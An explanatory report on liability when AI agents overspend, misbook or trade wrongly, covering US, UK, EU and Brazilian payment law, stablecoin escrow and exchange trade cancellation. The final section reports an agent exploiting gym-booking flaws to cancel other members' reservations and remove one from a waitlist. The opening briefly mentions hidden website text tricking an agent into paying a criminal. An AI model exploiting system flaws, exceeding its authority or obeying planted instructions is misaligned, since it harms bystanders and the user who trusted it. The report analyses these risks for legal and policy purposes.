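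Someone might also hack the agent. The CFPB gives the example of a customer who shares her debit card details with a payment app to set up a mobile wallet. A criminal then hacks her phone and uses the wallet to make a transfer. That transfer is unauthorised even though she shared the details willingly. The same reasoning should cover a transfer by a criminal who steals card details from an agent's provider. It's less clear whether a transfer is unauthorised if a criminal uses hidden text on a website to trick the agent into paying him, without ever getting the card details. The user could argue that this is like hacking, but the bank could reply that the agent she chose made the payment.

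The "no benefit" condition could defeat her claim even if she showed that the agent lacked authority, because a user who sleeps in the $230 room has received something for her money. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) describes a 2001 case in which a Connecticut appeals court applied the same idea to a credit card. A man received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account, and the court held that he couldn't call the charges unauthorised because he had benefited. Checking in could therefore weaken a user's argument that a booking was unauthorised.

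Goodwin seems right about the ordinary case, in which the user hands over her card and the agent makes an honest mistake. The user has a much stronger claim if a criminal stole her details or the provider lied to get them. She can also protect herself from the next mistake by telling her bank that the agent may no longer make transfers. The exclusion doesn't apply after that, so it is worth notifying the bank even if she has little hope of getting the $30 back.

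### What banks and officials have proposed

The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, is less certain than Goodwin. Its January 2026 white paper followed a two-day meeting in autumn 2025 with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. The paper warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes, but it calls the application of the access-device exclusion to AI "unclear, at best". It also reports that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents that make payments.

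Participants worried about what the user could do after her bank refused to correct the transfer. She might sue the agent's provider for selling a defective product, but the lawyers would cost far more than $30. Many online services also make customers accept arbitration and give up class actions, which would otherwise let thousands of people with small losses share the legal costs. This weakens the comparison with lending a card to a brother, who is easy to find and may repay her to stay on good terms.

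The white paper concluded that changes to the law were unlikely soon and might be unnecessary. It suggested that the industry could write private rules covering developers, merchants and banks, as the card networks did when they promised cardholders more protection than the law required. The Consumer Bankers Association later seemed more interested in official rules. Its *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* argues that the 1978 Act helped electronic payments grow because people knew who was liable, and that AI needs similar clarity. Banks have their own interest in clear rules, which could make the user or the provider pay instead of them. While the rules are uncertain, banks still have to handle the complaints.

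Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to keep agents out of customer accounts and that lawyers expect disputes to reach court. Wells Fargo has told customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

A notice like that can't take away rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, because the Act makes such waivers invalid. If a customer's agent overspends, the notice mostly restates the regulation. If a criminal steals her card details from the agent's provider, she keeps her protection whatever she agreed to. But customers who read the notice may not know that, and some will probably never complain.

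The Clearing House, a US payments company, held a panel on this question at its annual conference in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. An agent sent to do one shopping task could also get access to more of a bank account than it needs for the purchase. A New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

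There are good reasons to favor the attorney's proposal. The provider can test the agent, make it respect a spending limit and spread the cost of occasional failures over all its users. A bank that can't see the limit can't do any of this. The rule would work better for a spending limit than for a subjective requirement like "quiet". A provider that had to pay whenever a user was unhappy might stop offering agents that buy things.

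Other officials have been less specific. Kaitlin Asrow, New York's acting financial regulator, said in June that she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as people use AI more (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*). Keeping the old rules unchanged would do little for a user whose agent overspends, because they include the exclusion that defeats the user's claim. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller's remarks in September were about authentication. PYMNTS's *Fed’s Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026) describes AI as forcing banks to add another layer to the usual check that a payer is allowed to pay.

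On 2 December, House lawmakers asked witnesses who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority, and the payments technology company FIS told them to look to existing payment rules, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). For a debit card, those rules would generally leave the loss with the user.

### The UK and the EU

British law puts more weight on what the user agreed to. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the way she had agreed with her bank. The bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment.

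A British user could therefore argue that she consented to payments of up to $200, not to one of $230. Her bank might answer that she had agreed to treat any payment that passed the right security checks as hers. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), says the outcome will depend on how the rules on consent, the rules on liability for unauthorised payments, and the rules requiring the payer to keep to the terms of her card or account interact. He says someone must work out whether the agent exceeded its authority before anyone can allocate the loss.

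If a bank's terms forbid customers to share their login details with an agent and a customer does so anyway, the bank may argue that she broke the terms and should bear the loss. That argument is weaker in the US, because a bank can't use its contract or a customer's carelessness to increase her liability under Regulation E.

In July 2026, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked whether an AI agent is really a tool, with the user liable for everything it does. His reason was that software can't be held responsible for exceeding its instructions the way a human agent can. Treating the agent as a tool would be simple to apply, but he warned that it might lead users to restrict their agents in ways that hold back innovation.

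Separate rules cover payments that the bank carries out wrongly. If the agent gives the hotel's correct account number and the bank sends the money elsewhere, the bank is generally responsible. If the agent gives the wrong number and the bank uses it, the law treats the payment as correctly carried out, although the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. The user's claim then depends on whether she consented to a payment to that account, which is again a question about the agent's mandate.

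*When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, describes payments that are neither clearly authorised nor clearly unauthorised. An agent with permission to pay supplier invoices might misread an update and pay an invoice twice. Another might pay for goods that match a purchase order even though the buyer is disputing their quality. Both payments could pass every security check. Ashfords thinks that making users bear all such losses would destroy trust in agents, while making providers bear them all could make useful services too expensive. It suggests considering the limits the user set and how carefully each company behaved. That seems fair, but it would be slow and expensive to apply to a $230 hotel room.

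The UK Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), open from 14 July to 6 October, acknowledges that the 2017 regulations predate modern AI and "may not fully facilitate" its use. Question 15 asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents, but the consultation doesn't propose an answer. A separate Treasury plan on AI in finance makes it a high priority to work out who is accountable when agents transact and how to settle the resulting disputes. It calls for industry to lead on standards, with legislation where appropriate.

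In the consultation, the government is also considering moving many detailed requirements from legislation into the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator. The regulator could then change the rules on agents more quickly as the technology develops. The government says it may keep key consumer rights in legislation, where they would be harder to weaken.

The EU's current Payment Services Directive uses the same basic test of consent, because the UK wrote its 2017 regulations to implement that directive. The EU has been negotiating a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation to replace it, which the UK consultation described in July as provisionally agreed. Until the new rules apply, an EU user whose agent overspends has to argue about consent under the current directive.

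British banks must also reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending him money. This protection exists because the ordinary refund rules don't help a victim who approved the payment herself. It doesn't cover an agent's honest mistake, such as paying a genuine invoice twice. The supplier has deceived nobody, so the user has to ask it for the money back. The payment to the noisy hotel isn't covered either, because it didn't involve fraud.

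A payment to a fake hotel website would be harder to classify. If the site fooled the user into approving the payment, she would be a typical victim of this kind of fraud. If it fooled only her agent, and she approved nothing herself, her bank could argue that no customer was deceived. She could reply that if the law treats the agent's payment as hers, it should also treat her as having been deceived.

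## What can be done when the payment system allows no reversal?

Chargebacks and bank error rules work because a bank can take money back from the seller or repay the customer itself. If the agent pays the hotel by instant bank transfer or in stablecoins, the payment is final within seconds. The user then has to find someone able and willing to return the money, unless she had arranged for a third party to hold it before it reached the hotel.

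### Why these payments become final so fast

With a card, the hotel gets an approval first and the money later, but an instant transfer combines the two steps. In Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank operates, the money reaches the payee's account in seconds, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026). By the time the user reads her agent's message about the booking, the hotel may already have spent the money.

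A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, records who owns each token. Once those computers have accepted a transfer, the payer's bank can't reverse it, and often no bank is involved. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, compares such payments to cash in *Refund Protocol* (2025).

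Final payment lets a hotel hand over the key without worrying that the guest will dispute the charge four months later. *The Chargeback Gap*, published by Spark, a company that sells crypto payment technology, puts the cost of card chargebacks to merchants at $33.79 billion worldwide in 2025. Final payments prevent "friendly fraud", in which customers dispute purchases they really made. But some of those chargebacks presumably went to customers whose goods never arrived, and who would bear the loss if payments were final.

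### How an agent pays through x402

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed x402 to let software pay for things inside an ordinary web request. The name comes from the web status code "402 Payment Required". A Linux Foundation body now looks after the standard, according to the Stellar Development Foundation's *x402 on Stellar*.

In the sequence Fachler describes, writing for the same foundation, an agent asks a server for something, such as a set of hotel reviews, and the server replies with a price. The agent authorises a stablecoin payment, and the server delivers the reviews. The agent needs no account with the seller, and no human has to enter billing details.

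The law firm FBT Gibbons notes that the x402 payment protocol gives consumers, merchants and issuers no right to reverse a payment. The firm also thinks a user who pays this way loses the protection of Regulation E. If an agent buys reviews that turn out to be fake, it can't return them for a refund, and the seller has already been paid.

Most of these payments are tiny. *Coinbase's Agentic.Market* (Noda, April 2026) reported that x402 had processed more than 165 million transactions worth about $50 million, an average of roughly 30 cents each. Few users would dispute a 30-cent charge, but an agent stuck in a loop could buy the same useless reviews 1,000 times before anyone noticed, which would cost its user about $300.

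When a payment can't be reversed, the payer's best protection is a limit that applies before payment. According to Fireblocks, which sells software for managing digital assets, an x402 payer can sign a maximum amount, and the service that settles the payment can charge anything up to it. Fireblocks also keeps spending limits in the wallet's rules instead of the agent's code. These rules can cap each payment, restrict who gets paid or require approval above a certain amount. A $200 cap would stop the agent from paying $230 for a room, even if it had misread its instructions.

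### Who can get the money back

The user can start by asking the hotel for a refund. A Pix payee can return all or part of a payment within 90 days, for any reason, according to Banco Central do Brasil's guide to returns, *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*. Crypto refunds are also voluntary, because payment processors don't control the blockchain and so can't force a merchant to refund, according to Spark's *Dispute Resolution Without Chargebacks*. A hotel that cares about its reviews may still agree. If the agent got one character of an address wrong and the money went to a stranger, the stranger has much less reason to return it, and the user may have no way of contacting them.

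The user's bank may be able to send a recall request, which asks the payee's bank to return the money. The user can't send one herself, and the grounds are often narrow. In Pix, her bank can make such a request if its own systems sent the wrong amount, sent one payment twice or sent a payment that nobody ordered. The payee's bank has 48 hours to check the claim and return whatever money is available. The Banco Central do Brasil doesn't count it as a bank failure if the agent ordered two payments when the user wanted one, or entered the wrong payee, because the bank followed the agent's instructions.

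A stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze the tokens after a payment. FBT Gibbons says that many issuers keep this power, and that most require a request from the government or law enforcement before they use it. The user can report a theft to the police, but she has no standard procedure for making the issuer act. A complaint about quality, such as a disappointing hotel room, is very unlikely to lead to a freeze. A freeze also only stops the thief from moving the tokens, so someone still has to decide who owns them and return them to her.

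The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law, does little to change this. It covers issuers' reserves and the redemption of stablecoins for ordinary money. The law firm FBT Gibbons finds no consumer dispute process in it comparable to Regulation E, though the firm described the Act as still pending in 2026, when it had been law since July 2025. The right to redeem belongs to whoever holds the stablecoins, so it doesn't help the customer once her agent has paid the hotel.

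The user can also go to court, and so can her colleague, who has no standing in any of the other procedures. A court can order the hotel to pay, or order a bank or an issuer to freeze what it controls. A court order is more useful against a hotel with a known address than against the anonymous owner of a wallet, but a lawyer would probably cost more than the $180 room.

### Brazil's return mechanism for Pix

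Brazil has kept instant payments final while giving banks a way to recover money after a fraud. Under its Special Return Mechanism, in force since November 2021, the bank of a customer who received a Pix payment can debit his account without asking for his consent each time. Banks must write this power into their contracts and turn away customers who won't accept it.

Suppose the agent pays a fake hotel. The user has 80 days from the payment to report it to her bank, and since October 2025 the bank's app has had a button for this. The bank must open a case immediately, and must do so within 30 minutes for 95% of reports. It must not ask for a police report or assess her story first, because the delay could give the thief time to empty the account.

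The payee's bank must then block the disputed amount at once. If the account holds less, the bank blocks the whole balance and any money that arrives during the investigation. The bank has seven days to decide whether its customer committed fraud. If it finds fraud, the user's bank has 72 hours to request the money, and each bank that holds some of it normally has six hours to send it. With four such banks, the process takes about 11 days if every bank uses all its time.

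Unlike a US bank investigating an error, the user's bank doesn't have to give her provisional credit. The money stays frozen in the payee's account while the banks decide. If the account is empty, neither bank normally has to repay her from its own funds. The payee's bank might be tempted to side with its own customer, but the Banco Central do Brasil makes it responsible for the loss if it rejects a complaint that turns out to be genuine.

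The mechanism originally reached only the first account that received the money, and thieves soon learned to move it on. Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto 105/2025–BCB* (2025), which changed the rules, reports that the mechanism had returned about R$1.4 billion by June 2025, a small share of what people had asked for. Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025) gives an average recovery of 9.3% of the contested value in 2025. Some of the contested payments weren't fraud, so the recovery rate for genuine fraud was probably somewhat higher, but most victims' money was not recovered.

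Brazil's central bank therefore added tracing. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026) shows that the procedure became compulsory for banks on 2 February 2026 and that its reach was due to expand on 11 May. Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0 de valores* (2026) reported that the central bank later confirmed tracing through several layers of accounts had been running since that date.

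In the central bank's worked example, a fraudster takes 1,000 from a victim and spreads it across other people's accounts. The system looks for the transfers most likely to have carried the stolen money and sends the receiving banks requests to block that money. The fraudster's own account is empty. The banks recover 200 from one later account, nothing from another and 50 from a third. The last account's bank blocks 800 but returns only the 750 still missing, so the victim gets everything back.

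If a bank decides that its customer wasn't part of the fraud, the system drops from the recovery any accounts that the money reached only through that customer. It does this even if another bank has already blocked money in those accounts.

The 9.3% figure dates from before tracing began. In March 2026 the Banco Central do Brasil was still working on indicators of how well the new procedure performs. A full recovery like the one in the example requires the money to still be in Brazilian bank accounts when the banks block it, so tracing can do little once a thief has withdrawn it as cash.

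#### Mistakes that Pix doesn't cover

The mechanism is much less help with an agent's own mistakes. The Banco Central do Brasil excludes payments to the wrong person, repeated payments and purchases that the payer regrets. It also excludes ordinary disputes with sellers, such as late delivery or a product that didn't quite meet expectations, and sends those to the courts. The noisy room is that kind of dispute, so the user couldn't use the mechanism, though she might have won a chargeback if the hotel had promised her a quiet room.

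The fake hotel is different because the payee committed fraud. Brazil's mechanism applies even if the payer approved the payment with a password or fingerprint. The British rules on push payment fraud raise the awkward question of whether a criminal deceived the user or only her agent. That should matter less in Brazil, where the main question is whether the payee was a fraudster.

Pix has one rule that would suit agents well. In June 2025 it introduced Pix Automático, which lets a customer authorise recurring payments to a business in advance. If her bank then sends a payment that doesn't match her authorisation, it must refund her from its own funds within 24 hours of her request, though it can try to recover the money from the payee afterwards. A similar rule for one-off purchases would protect a user whose agent paid $230 despite a $200 limit that her bank had on file.

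An agent might pay through a payment initiator, a company that starts payments for customers. The Banco Central do Brasil has postponed bringing these companies into the return mechanism until 2027 or later.

#### What honest payees risk

A quick freeze also hurts innocent payees. If a guest falsely reported a fraud, a small hotel's bank would have to block her payment before looking at the evidence, and the hotel could lose access to the money for a week. If the banks wrongly return the money, the hotel can contest the return, but its own bank may assess that complaint before opening a case, so the hotel doesn't get the immediate freeze that the guest got.

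In September 2026 the central bank extended the period for payees to contest a fraudulent return from 30 to 80 days, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix que pode ajudar a inibir* (2026). Payers and payees now both have 80 days. iG's *Nova regra do Pix amplia prazo para contestar golpe* (2026) explains that the longer period is for people who received a payment legitimately and then lost it to a fraudulent complaint. The Diario de Pernambuco article describes a scam that makes merchants lose money twice. For example, a fraudster might pay a shop, persuade it to send the money to another account and then report the original payment as fraud.

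### Adding a dispute stage before the payee gets the money

When a payment can't be reversed, the user and the hotel can agree to delay it. In escrow, a third party holds the money until the deal is complete or someone settles any dispute. The danger is that the third party loses the money or keeps it.

Circle designed its Refund Protocol to reduce that danger. The agent pays into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the money and releases it under fixed rules. An arbiter sets how long the contract holds each payment. During that time the hotel can refund the payment, and if it refuses, the user can appeal to the arbiter. The arbiter can send the money only to the hotel or to a refund address the payer chose in advance. If no one refunds the payment before the period ends, the hotel can withdraw it without the arbiter's help.

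The contract doesn't specify how the arbiter should decide. In the noisy room case, the arbiter would have to choose between what the hotel advertised and what the user told her agent, just as a bank would in a card dispute. Circle leaves that judgement to people working outside the blockchain. It argues that arbiters have a reason to be fair because anyone can see how often they grant refunds. An arbiter's refund rate might expose one who always sides with hotels, but it doesn't show whether any particular decision was right.

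The hotel also has to wait for its money. If the user books in March for a stay in June, the contract must hold her $180 until June to help her if the room is noisy. The hotel can ask for the money early, and the arbiter can charge it an agreed fee. Circle suggests that an arbiter might hold back only 5% of a seller's receipts to cover disputes. If the hotel has withdrawn too much to fund a refund, the arbiter can pay the user and collect the debt from the hotel's later sales. If the hotel closes before repaying the debt, the arbiter will probably lose the money.

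Each payment also costs more in network fees, because the payer must deposit the money and the payee must withdraw it separately. Circle estimates that withdrawing a balance made up of 100 payments costs about ten times as much as withdrawing the same balance made up of ten payments. This could make the contract a poor fit for 30-cent purchases, though it might work well for hotel rooms.

An arbiter can still cheat. Circle gives the example of an arbiter who secretly buys hiking boots, receives a perfectly good pair and then grants himself a refund. The contract prevents him from sending other people's money to any address he likes, but it can't detect that he is also the customer.

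It also isn't clear who will arbitrate. In May, Leinonen (2026) wrote in *AsterPay as a MiCA-aligned arbiter for Circle's Refund Protocol* that the role was still open and offered his own company, AsterPay, for it. AsterPay proposes to handle x402 payments only where it has credentials on file for both the paying agent and the merchant. A user whose agent buys from an unknown seller, where the risk of fraud is probably higher, might therefore get no protection.

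Other developers are working on parts of the problem. ETHGlobal's *X402R&D* describes a hackathon project in which users file x402 disputes and neutral agents resolve them using set rules, evidence and deadlines. AlgoVoi's *x402-refund-receipt* (2026), a proposed standard, defines a common record for full, partial and rejected refunds. It doesn't cover dispute resolution, so it would help a user prove that a seller had refused a refund but wouldn't give her anyone to appeal to.

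A more ambitious approach would make the token itself reversible. For a fixed period after a transfer, the payer could ask a panel of judges to freeze the tokens and later return them. This would protect payers who did not use escrow, but it would weaken the certainty that makes stablecoins attractive to sellers. If the hotel used the tokens to pay its laundry service the next morning, the judges would have to either take them from a business that did nothing wrong or leave the user without a refund. The hotel's suppliers might refuse such tokens until the period had passed, or accept them only at a discount.

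None of these designs would help the colleague whose booking the agent cancelled. Under the Refund Protocol, an arbiter who thought the colleague deserved $120 couldn't send it to him, because the refund can go only to the address the payer chose.

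## When have trades made by software been cancelled?

Stock exchanges had to deal with mistakes by automated programs long before AI agents existed. A faulty program can sell thousands of shares at an absurd price in a second, and the buyers may resell them before anyone notices. US exchanges cancel a completed trade only if its price differed from the market price by more than a margin published in advance. If a trading platform has no such rule, a court may have to determine years later what the people behind the programs knew.

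### How a US exchange cancels a trade

Under Nasdaq's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2022), a trade is clearly erroneous if one of its terms is obviously wrong, such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. In practice the exchange decides mainly by comparing the disputed price with a reference price, usually the price of the last sale of the same security on any US market before the trade.

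Only a member of the exchange, such as a broker, may ask for a review, so an investor whose agent sold her shares too cheaply has to get her broker to file the complaint. According to Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing*, the broker generally has 30 minutes from the trade to file. Nasdaq normally decides within another 30 minutes, and at the latest before the market opens on the next trading day. It charges a firm $250 for each unsuccessful complaint after the first two in a month.

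For a single stock that trades before 9:30 a.m. or after 4 p.m., the price must differ from the reference price by at least this much:

| Reference price | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 10% |
| Over $50 | 6% |

Suppose an agent sells 100 of its user's shares at 5 p.m., just after another sale of the same stock at $40. The threshold is 10%, or $4, so the trade qualifies for cancellation if the price was $36 or less. If the agent sold at $35.50, the user is $450 worse off and her broker has until 5:30 to complain. If it sold at $36.50, she is $350 worse off, but the trade will normally stand. Nasdaq may accept a complaint up to an hour after the trade if the price differed from $40 by more than three times the threshold, which here means a price below $28.

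The agent might instead sell 1,000 shares at $40 when the user wanted to sell 100. The error is obvious to her, but the exchange won't cancel the trade because the price was right. She can ask the buyer to agree to cancel it, or buy back 900 shares at the current price. If the price has hardly moved, the mistake costs her little, which is one reason a test based on price is less harsh than it looks.

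A member that loses a ruling can usually appeal. However, FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, the equivalent rule from the body that oversees US brokers, allows no appeal when FINRA rules jointly with other market overseers. Joint rulings tend to follow the largest disruptions, so members may have no appeal in the events that hurt the most people.

During normal trading hours, exchanges now rely mostly on preventing bad trades rather than cancelling them. The limit up-limit down system sets a moving price band for each stock and blocks trades outside it. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, let exchanges stop reviewing most trades inside the bands. The notice from the SEC (2022) lists a few exceptions, including securities that the system doesn't cover, such as warrants, and trades that an exchange's own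 technical fault let through. Nasdaq argued in the notice that the bands could be better protection than cancellation because they stop bad trades before they happen.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Exchanges had much more discretion to cancel trades before 2010. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. The Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes and then regained 543 in about a minute and a half, according to *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010). Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, told senators that one stock opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again.

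Many of these trades came from automatic orders. An investor might have told her broker to sell if a share fell below $35, expecting to get about $35. Once the price fell below $35, the order became an instruction to sell at whatever price was available. Some orders were matched with "stub quotes", offers to buy at prices such as one cent that trading firms posted only to satisfy a rule and never expected anyone to accept.

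As the markets closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40. The cancellations affected 326 securities, about 70% of them exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like stocks). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that more than 20,000 trades were cancelled.

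If a share was trading at $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it at $16 got it back, but one who sold at $17 lost 57.5% of its value and had no remedy, although both prices were plainly wrong. Neither investor could have known the cutoff for cancelling trades, because the exchanges hadn't set it yet.

Cancelling trades also hurt some buyers. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of these shares at $15 and resold them at $38 a few minutes later, for a profit of $23,000. The exchanges would cancel her purchase but not her sale, which was only 5% below the reference price. She would then owe 1,000 shares she didn't have. If she had to buy them at $40, she would lose $2,000. A trader who fears this has a good reason not to buy in the next crash, when buyers are most needed.

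*Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a report by the staff of two regulators published less than two weeks after the crash, called for a more predictable way of cancelling trades. That September, the SEC (2010) approved new rules that reduced the exchanges' discretion and set a threshold of 30% for events involving 20 or more securities.

### Knight Capital

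A software error at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, severely tested the new rules on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician failed to copy new order-routing code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so the old function started running when customers' orders arrived with that signal.

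The function was supposed to break a customer's order into smaller ones and stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and hadn't retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

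The New York Stock Exchange examined irregular trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). In those six, it cancelled trades priced at least 30% above or below that day's opening price. All other trades stood, including Knight's. *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Knight wanted many more trades cancelled but the SEC held to its rules.

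All of these trades were errors in the sense that nobody at Knight had wanted them, but the people on the other side couldn't see that. An investor who sold Knight a share for $10.80 after it had opened at $10 had got a good price, and might already have spent the money. Knight could have prevented the mistake. Its system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. It also had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges over its inadequate controls.

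Making Knight bear the loss didn't protect everyone. Its trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10% while making up over half of their trading volume. Other investors therefore traded at distorted prices, which helped some and hurt others, and most had no trade that the exchange would cancel. Still, unlike investors in 2010, they knew the cancellation threshold in advance. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's note on the incident, quotes Schapiro as saying that clearly defined rules had given the market certainty.

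### Quoine v B2C2

*Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in February 2020, shows what can happen without an agreed threshold. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it through its own program, which took prices from other exchanges and placed many of the platform's orders. B2C2, a professional trading firm, also used a program to trade there.

On 19 April 2017, one ether, a cryptocurrency, was worth about 0.04 bitcoin. A fault in Quoine's systems cut its program off from outside prices, so the program stopped placing new orders, leaving few orders on the platform. B2C2's program normally based its prices on other people's orders. When there were too few, it used a backup price that its programmer had built in, and offered ether at 10 bitcoin each.

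Two other customers had borrowed ether to trade with. Because of the distorted prices, the platform's software wrongly flagged them as no longer having enough collateral and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's. In 15 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades without B2C2's consent. Under its terms with customers, completed orders were irreversible. Quoine had also posted a notice that it might cancel trades made at abnormal prices, but the courts held that this notice wasn't part of its contract with B2C2. The Court of Appeal therefore agreed with the trial judge that Quoine had broken the contract, unless the trades had never been valid.

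Quoine argued that the trades weren't binding because the two customers had bought by mistake. This argument usually fails in contract law, since nobody could rely on a deal if the other side could escape it by proving a private misunderstanding. The main exception is when one party knows that the other is mistaken about a term of the contract and takes the deal anyway, which makes the contract void. Under Singapore law, a court can also set a contract aside if one party ought to have known of the other's mistake and behaved unconscionably.

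A program doesn't know anything in the sense this law requires, so four of the five judges considered the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that anyone who accepted the 10-bitcoin price would be making a mistake, and whether he meant to take advantage of it. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 if its program ever lacked market data, and the court accepted that he hadn't foreseen these trades. The majority added that the two customers had wrongly assumed the platform would never fail so badly. This wasn't a mistake about a term of the contract, because the customers had agreed that the platform could buy at the best available price.

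Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought the law had to adapt to trades that no human considers when they happen. His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so he would have let Quoine undo the trades.

The majority's approach protects programmers from being judged in hindsight, but it favours those who give little thought to what could go wrong. A programmer who thinks carefully about how a strange price might arise is more likely to have the knowledge that lets a court cancel the trade. Mance's approach avoids this problem and gives the more sensible result when the price is 250 times too high, but it gives much less guidance when the price is only 50% too high.

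AI agents make the majority's test harder to apply. The case involved deterministic programs, which always respond to the same input in the same way, and the trial judge said the law might need to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own. B2C2's programmer had typed in the number 10, but an AI agent might choose a price that neither its provider nor its user had considered, so there may be nobody whose knowledge a court could use to decide the case.

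### Fixed rules and obvious errors

A rule announced beforehand would have served everyone better in the Quoine case. If the contract had let Quoine cancel any trade at more than twice the market price, B2C2 would have had little basis for a dispute. The parties waited almost three years for a final ruling on liability, whereas Nasdaq usually decides within an hour of the trade. A fixed threshold also limits favouritism. Quoine ran the platform, and its own fault had caused the trades, so it was a poor judge of whether to reverse them.

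A fixed rule lets some obvious errors stand. Any threshold treats two nearly identical trades differently, as with the sales at $35.50 and $36.50, and a test based on price misses an agent that sells the wrong share at the right price. Fewer errors would stand if exchanges let officials consider more circumstances, but traders would again have to guess which trades will be cancelled. For shares, the fixed rule seems clearly better, because prices move quickly, people resell within seconds, and a professional firm can insure itself against the remaining errors or build better controls.

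### From traders to consumers

Much of this depends on features of the stock market that ordinary shopping lacks. One share in a company is the same as another, so the last sale is a fair guide to the right price. Hotel rooms differ, and a hotel may reasonably charge twice as much during a festival. A 30% threshold could cancel good bookings, and it would not cancel the room above the nightclub, because $180 was a normal price. A 30-minute deadline would also not help a guest who discovers the problem at bedtime.

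When a seller posts an absurd price, the law of mistake usually determines whether consumers can enforce the sale. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2005, a website had offered laser printers for S$66 instead of S$3,854. Six people ordered 1,606 of them, and the website's software confirmed the orders automatically. The court held that the seller didn't have to deliver because the buyers knew the price was a mistake.

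Suppose a hotel accidentally lists a $180 room for $1.80 and an agent books it while its user is asleep. The user knew nothing about the price, and the agent's provider had probably never thought about that hotel. Under the majority's approach in Quoine, the hotel might have to honour the booking. Under Mance's, it could cancel, because any reasonable guest would spot the error. Mance's approach looks fairer here, particularly if the hotel cancels before the user has made other plans. It would also help a user whose agent paid $18,000 for the same room because the hotel's software misplaced a decimal point.

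Price bands are easier to apply to AI agents than cancellation is. A band around the usual price would hold both the $18,000 payment and the $1.80 one until the user confirmed them, whereas a spending cap would stop only the larger one.

The Knight case is a weaker guide to who should pay when a consumer's agent goes wrong. Knight ran its own software, had a legal duty to control it and could have stopped it. A consumer chooses her agent but can't inspect its code or test it before each purchase. Knight's customers didn't pay for the faulty server's errors when it handled their 212 orders. By that comparison, the consumer is closer to those customers, and the agent's provider is closer to Knight.

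## What can someone do who never used the agent?

In April 2026 an Australian man's AI agent was trying to book him into popular classes at his gym. It found flaws in the booking software that let it book earlier than the rules allowed and cancel other members' reservations. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, the agent then removed another member from a waitlist while testing what it could do. When asked to reverse this, it reported that it couldn't restore the member's place.

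That member had no contract with the agent's provider, no payment to dispute and no trade to cancel. Someone in this position cannot use chargebacks, bank error rules or exchange rules and has to rely on general law. General law helps people who dealt with the agent, such as sellers, a fair amount, but it helps bystanders whose only loss was financial much less.

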